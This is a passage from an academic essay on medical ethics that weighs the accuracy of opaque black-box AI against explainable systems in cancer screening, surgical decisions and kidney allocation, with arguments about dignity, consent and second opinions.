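An operation is different because, Holm argues, deciding what to do always depends partly on the patient's values, so no prediction can settle it, however accurate. Even if a system could predict with certainty that the woman with lung cancer would live for nine years with surgery, short of breath throughout, and for six years without it, breathing normally, it would still be up to her which was better. The objection from accuracy is therefore strongest when the system answers a factual question, such as whether someone has cancer, and weaker when it chooses a treatment, because there may be no single correct answer.

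### From accurate systems to healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that preferring accurate black boxes can also be a lethal prejudice. A correct output helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. According to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, this is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

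A little reluctance to act on the black box's warnings would be enough to reverse the result of the screening example. If doctors ignored 11 of the black box's 184 correct warnings and acted on all 174 of the explainable system's, the explainable system would lead to treatment for 174 patients and the black box for 173.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that designers may have reason to build explainable systems even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice, since a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that London is wrong about what doctors ought to prefer. If surgeons disliked washing their hands, a hospital would try to change their behaviour before accepting more infections. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude only that accuracy should not automatically take priority, and they don't want to ban black boxes.

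Buijsman also argues that people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations, and cites two experiments. In one, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those given a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. In the other, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

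Neither experiment was about medicine, and Buijsman accepts that current methods of explaining black boxes usually do little to improve people's decisions. An interpretable model might help more, but that would need testing.

A bigger problem with using these replies to defend the five-step argument is that they concern cases where a person stands between the system and the patient, whereas the argument is about sole reliance on the system. If nobody judges the case, nobody can ignore a correct warning or become careless about checking. Hospital managers could even cite the recruiters as a reason to remove the clinician.

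However, one of Buijsman's points applies to autonomous systems as well. Explanations may help people find mistakes and correct their causes, so an explainable system might improve faster. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 new people every year, again including 200 who are ill. The black box finds 184 of them each year. The explainable system finds 174 in the first year, and its staff learn enough from complaints and missed cases to find four more each year. After six years, the totals are equal:

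184 × 6 = 1,104

174 + 178 + 182 + 186 + 190 + 194 = 1,104

By then the explainable system would have a sensitivity of 97 per cent, which seems optimistic, and the engineers could have improved the black box too by retraining it on the cancers it had missed. Explanations would therefore have to speed up improvement a great deal to make up for a worse start.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no reason based on outcomes to prefer a less accurate, explainable process. Anyone who still objects must appeal to something other than outcomes.

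### Dignity as a limit and as a weight

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask whether courts should use more interpretable systems even if they are less accurate. They think the answer depends partly on whether being able to contest a decision is valuable because it corrects errors or because it respects the dignity of the person affected. If only correcting errors matters, the screening clinic should choose the black box, since it makes fewer of them. If being able to contest a decision is a form of respect, people may be entitled to it even when it corrects no errors.

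Most of us would want a hearing before being sent to prison, even if a machine that decided without one convicted fewer innocent people. Screening isn't much like a trial, because a court can avoid wronging a defendant by leaving her alone, but a hospital that doesn't screen people lets some of them die of cancer. The comparison fits the lung cancer case better, because there the hospital refuses a patient something she needs.

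Some defenders of the argument may treat dignity as a limit that no gain can override, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did when it overturned a law that allowed hijacked airliners to be shot down. Withholding an explanation would then be wrong even if the black box found a thousand more cancers. This is very hard to accept, because if the explainable system found only 100 of the 200 cancers, almost everyone would want the hospital to use the black box. A defender who agrees must either treat dignity as one value among others, or say that the limit no longer applies when enough lives are at stake and explain how many are enough.

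If dignity is one value to weigh against others, the hospital has to compare 10,000 explanations with ten missed cancers. Asking whether 1,000 explanations are worth one missed cancer seems the wrong way to compare them. A healthy woman who goes home without an explanation has a mild complaint, while a woman who dies because the system missed her cancer has a very serious one. Even thousands of mild complaints don't clearly outweigh a death. So if dignity is only one value among others, the hospital should probably use the black box.

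A defender could propose a narrower limit. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, suggest that we may want to exclude race, ethnicity and religion from decisions about who gets a kidney, whatever the consequences. Many people accept that limit. But giving nobody an explanation isn't obviously the same kind of wrong as using race to rank patients, because it treats all patients alike, while ranking them by race treats some as worth less than others.

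Perhaps the limit should instead forbid hospitals from refusing a patient treatment she needs when nobody can answer for the refusal. This would protect the lung cancer patient without making the screening clinic give up ten diagnoses. It also fits the idea of equal rank, which entitles people to a hearing before others decide against them. But anyone who proposes this limit has to accept that some patients will die because of it if surgeons make more mistakes than the system.

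### When there isn't enough for everyone

Jon Rueda and colleagues argued in 2022 that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources. Scarcity does change the objection from accuracy. When the screening clinic finds one person's cancer, nobody else loses anything. But if 100 people need a kidney and only 50 are available, half will go without, whoever ranks them. Although a more accurate ranking might give the 50 recipients more years of life in total, it would do little to reassure someone ranked 57th who suspects the system treated her unfairly.

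A patient called Tom, in an example from Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think he is entitled to a justification rather than an explanation. The justification might refer to how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how much longer he could expect to live than other patients. Giving him these reasons may affirm his dignity even if it doesn't change the decision or help him challenge it.

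They also show that a ranking can be hard to justify however the system produced it. In an extreme version of the case, the algorithm ranks 50 white patients, all over 50 and in poor health, above 50 Black patients, all aged 30 or under and in good health. Anyone can see from this ranking that something has probably gone wrong.

But a ranking can be fair overall and still put Tom in the wrong place. Without an explanation, the hospital can find reasons that would support a low position, but it can't tell whether those reasons put him 57th rather than 40th. It could still rank him again using criteria it can state, and check whether he comes out in roughly the same place.

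In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva denies that rationing requires explainable systems. Da Silva uses a test from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires rationing decisions to be public, to rest on relevant reasons that the people concerned can be expected to accept, and to be open to appeal, with rules to enforce these conditions. Da Silva thinks hospitals can meet these conditions with an opaque system. They clearly can when deciding whether to buy the system, because officials can publish their reasons and others can dispute them. It is less clear that they can when using the system to rank Tom, because an appeal panel could not check whether his rank depended only on relevant considerations.

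Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think that distributing scarce vaccines by lottery could be justified in an emergency. A fair lottery doesn't insult the people who lose, even though they get no reason that concerns them in particular. Respect for dignity therefore can't always require reasons about the individual, which is a problem for the strictest reading of premise 2. But everyone can understand how a lottery works, and observers can check that nobody has rigged it, whereas Tom can't check his ranking in that way.

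### What people would choose before they knew

Before the scan, none of the 10,000 people knows whether she is ill. Using the black box lowers each person's risk of having a missed cancer by 1 in 1,000. If three of the ten extra missed patients would die, it lowers her risk of death by 3 in 10,000. Many people would give up an explanation for that reduction in risk, especially since they are probably healthy.

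If every patient would choose the black box for her own sake, the hospital can say that it isn't sacrificing anyone's dignity for other people's benefit. This reasoning also fits Kant's concern with whether people could agree to how others treat them. A patient can easily agree to the more accurate test, whereas the lender in Kant's example could not agree to a false promise of repayment.

The benefit could be much larger in a case like the lung cancer patient's. In the invented trial described earlier, 80 per cent of patients were alive after five years when the system chose their treatment, compared with 74 per cent when surgeons chose. Someone who didn't yet know what the system would advise might gladly let it choose, since their chance of surviving five years would be six percentage points higher. So the objection from accuracy can be strongest in the same cases where an unexplained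 refusal would hurt most.

However, the reasoning assumes that everyone has the same chance of benefiting. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people belong to a minority, and that the two systems' results divide up as follows:

| | Black box finds | Explainable system finds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (180 ill) | 171 | 157 |
| Minority (20 ill) | 13 | 17 |
| Total (200 ill) | 184 | 174 |

The black box still finds ten more cancers overall, but a woman who knows she belongs to the minority has good reason to prefer the explainable system. Even if she would choose the black box without knowing which group she belonged to, the hospital can't treat that hypothetical choice as her agreement.

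Besides, people who would have agreed to something haven't necessarily agreed to it. If you take your neighbour's car without asking, she can fairly complain even if she would have lent it to you. The obvious solution is to ask people first.

### Giving up the explanation

The hospital could offer each person the choice between the two systems. If 7,000 people choose the black box and 3,000 choose the explainable system, and both groups are equally likely to be ill, the hospital will find about 181 of the 200 cancers:

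(140 × 0.92) + (60 × 0.87) = 128.8 + 52.2 = 181

That is only three fewer than if everyone had used the black box, and the extra risk falls on people who accepted it in return for an explanation. This seems better than imposing either system on everyone, as long as people understand what they are choosing. Da Silva thinks doctors should probably tell patients when a system is opaque. They should also tell patients how accurate each system is for people like them, and the hospital must not make anyone give up an explanation to get a scan.

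A patient who declines to hear her doctor's reasons can still ask for them later, but one who chooses the black box can't, because nobody has any reasons to give her. The hospital could partly make up for this by promising that a doctor will look at her scan if she later asks, which would cost little if few people asked.

Premise 2 doesn't allow for such an agreement as it stands, but a defender could amend it to say that someone must be able to give the patient reasons unless she has freely agreed otherwise. The conclusion would then forbid relying on a black box alone without the patient's consent. Dignity doesn't seem to require more. If an adult prefers a better chance of survival to an explanation, a hospital that overrules her for the sake of her dignity treats her rather like a child.

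Someone else must choose for patients who can't consent. Parents might reasonably choose the more accurate system for an infant, since he wouldn't understand an explanation, though they might want one themselves. An advocate for an unconscious woman whose wishes nobody knows would have to consider her interests, which the more accurate system will often serve better.

In the lung cancer case, the patient never agreed to anything, and signing a consent form might not have made much difference. If the hospital had told her that a computer would decide and that no surgeon would otherwise consider her for an operation, her agreement would not have been very free.

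### Substitutes for an explanation

Even without the lung cancer patient's agreement, a hospital might be able to protect her by letting her refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, a right Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended. If she refused before the system scored her, a surgeon would have to assess her himself and could then tell her his reasons. But if the system is more accurate than he is, she would be giving up a better chance of the right decision. If she first learned about the system when it was used to refuse her, the right would help her only if the hospital let the surgeon disregard its score of 0.82.

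Ploug and Holm also want patients to be able to contest a system's recommendations. According to Buijsman, they list four things a patient might contest: the data, bias, the system's performance and its role in the decision. The lung cancer patient might discover that someone had entered another patient's breathing test in her record. She might ask how often the system is wrong about women her age, and whether anyone can overrule it. The hospital could respond to all of this without understanding how the network reached its recommendation.

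But Buijsman argues that a patient who wants to challenge the reasoning behind a decision has no good alternative to an explanation. If the data are correct but the system gives far too much weight to an old scar on her lung, she won't know what to object to. She can argue that surgery would be good for her, but the hospital can't tell whether the system has already taken her argument into account.

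Institutions can explain why they rely on a system even when they can't explain its individual outputs. In 2022, Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argued that doctors need this kind of explanation, including how the system's accuracy was measured and how auditors look for bias and failures. Da Silva similarly argues that clinical trials, regulators and professional guidelines already help justify treatments that doctors don't fully understand.

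Da Silva imagines a system that meets high standards in varied groups of patients, continues to meet them on new data, and leads to better health than the average clinician would. If a SHAP analysis then gave an odd account of which inputs mattered, Da Silva would investigate further but leave the system in use. This seems right if the evidence is that good, since the SHAP analysis may be wrong. But Da Silva sets out to defend "at least lower risk" systems, and refusing surgery for a small, treatable tumour is not a low-risk decision.

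The lung cancer patient might be reassured to learn that the system did well in a large trial, that an outside auditor checks it every year, and that it works as well for women as for men. She would then know why the hospital trusts it. But every other patient would hear the same, so she still wouldn't know why the hospital has refused *her*.

A second opinion from a surgeon who examines her comes much closer, because he can tell her what he found and discuss what she wants. The difficulty is what to do if he disagrees with the system. Suppose that in 1,000 cases like hers, the system gives the right advice in 850 and surgeons do in 750. They disagree in 240 cases, and the system is right in 170 of these and the surgeon in 70. The hospital would then make 100 more mistakes by always following the surgeon than by always following the system.

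A surgeon who disagrees with a black-box system could tell the patient that he sees no reason against operating, but that the system advises against it for reasons nobody knows and is right in about 71 per cent of such disagreements. Some patients would then decide against surgery. Others would want the tumour out enough to accept a 29 per cent chance that the surgeon was right. The success rate is helpful here because the patient also hears the surgeon's reasons and makes the decision.

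Buijsman recommends using systems for tasks that leave people able to explain the final decision. One sepsis system, for example, suggests which tests to run, so that doctors can base the diagnosis on results they understand. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system assessed mammograms independently, and a warning from either could lead to further investigation.

The screening clinic could copy the Swedish arrangement. If a radiologist caught half of the 16 cancers that the black box missed, the clinic would find 192 of the 200, more than either system finds alone. The drawbacks would be the radiologist's time and more false alarms, rather than ten missed cancers. Everyone the clinic cleared could also ask what the radiologist had seen. A clinic without enough radiologists would still have to choose between the two systems.

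The lung cancer patient's hospital could do something similar by having a surgeon assess her and write down his view before he sees the score. If his view and the score both weighed against an operation, he could give her his own reasons. If they conflicted, he could tell her so and let her choose. The hospital would still use the surgeon's time it had hoped to save, but it would lose accuracy only when patients chose to go against a correct recommendation from the system.
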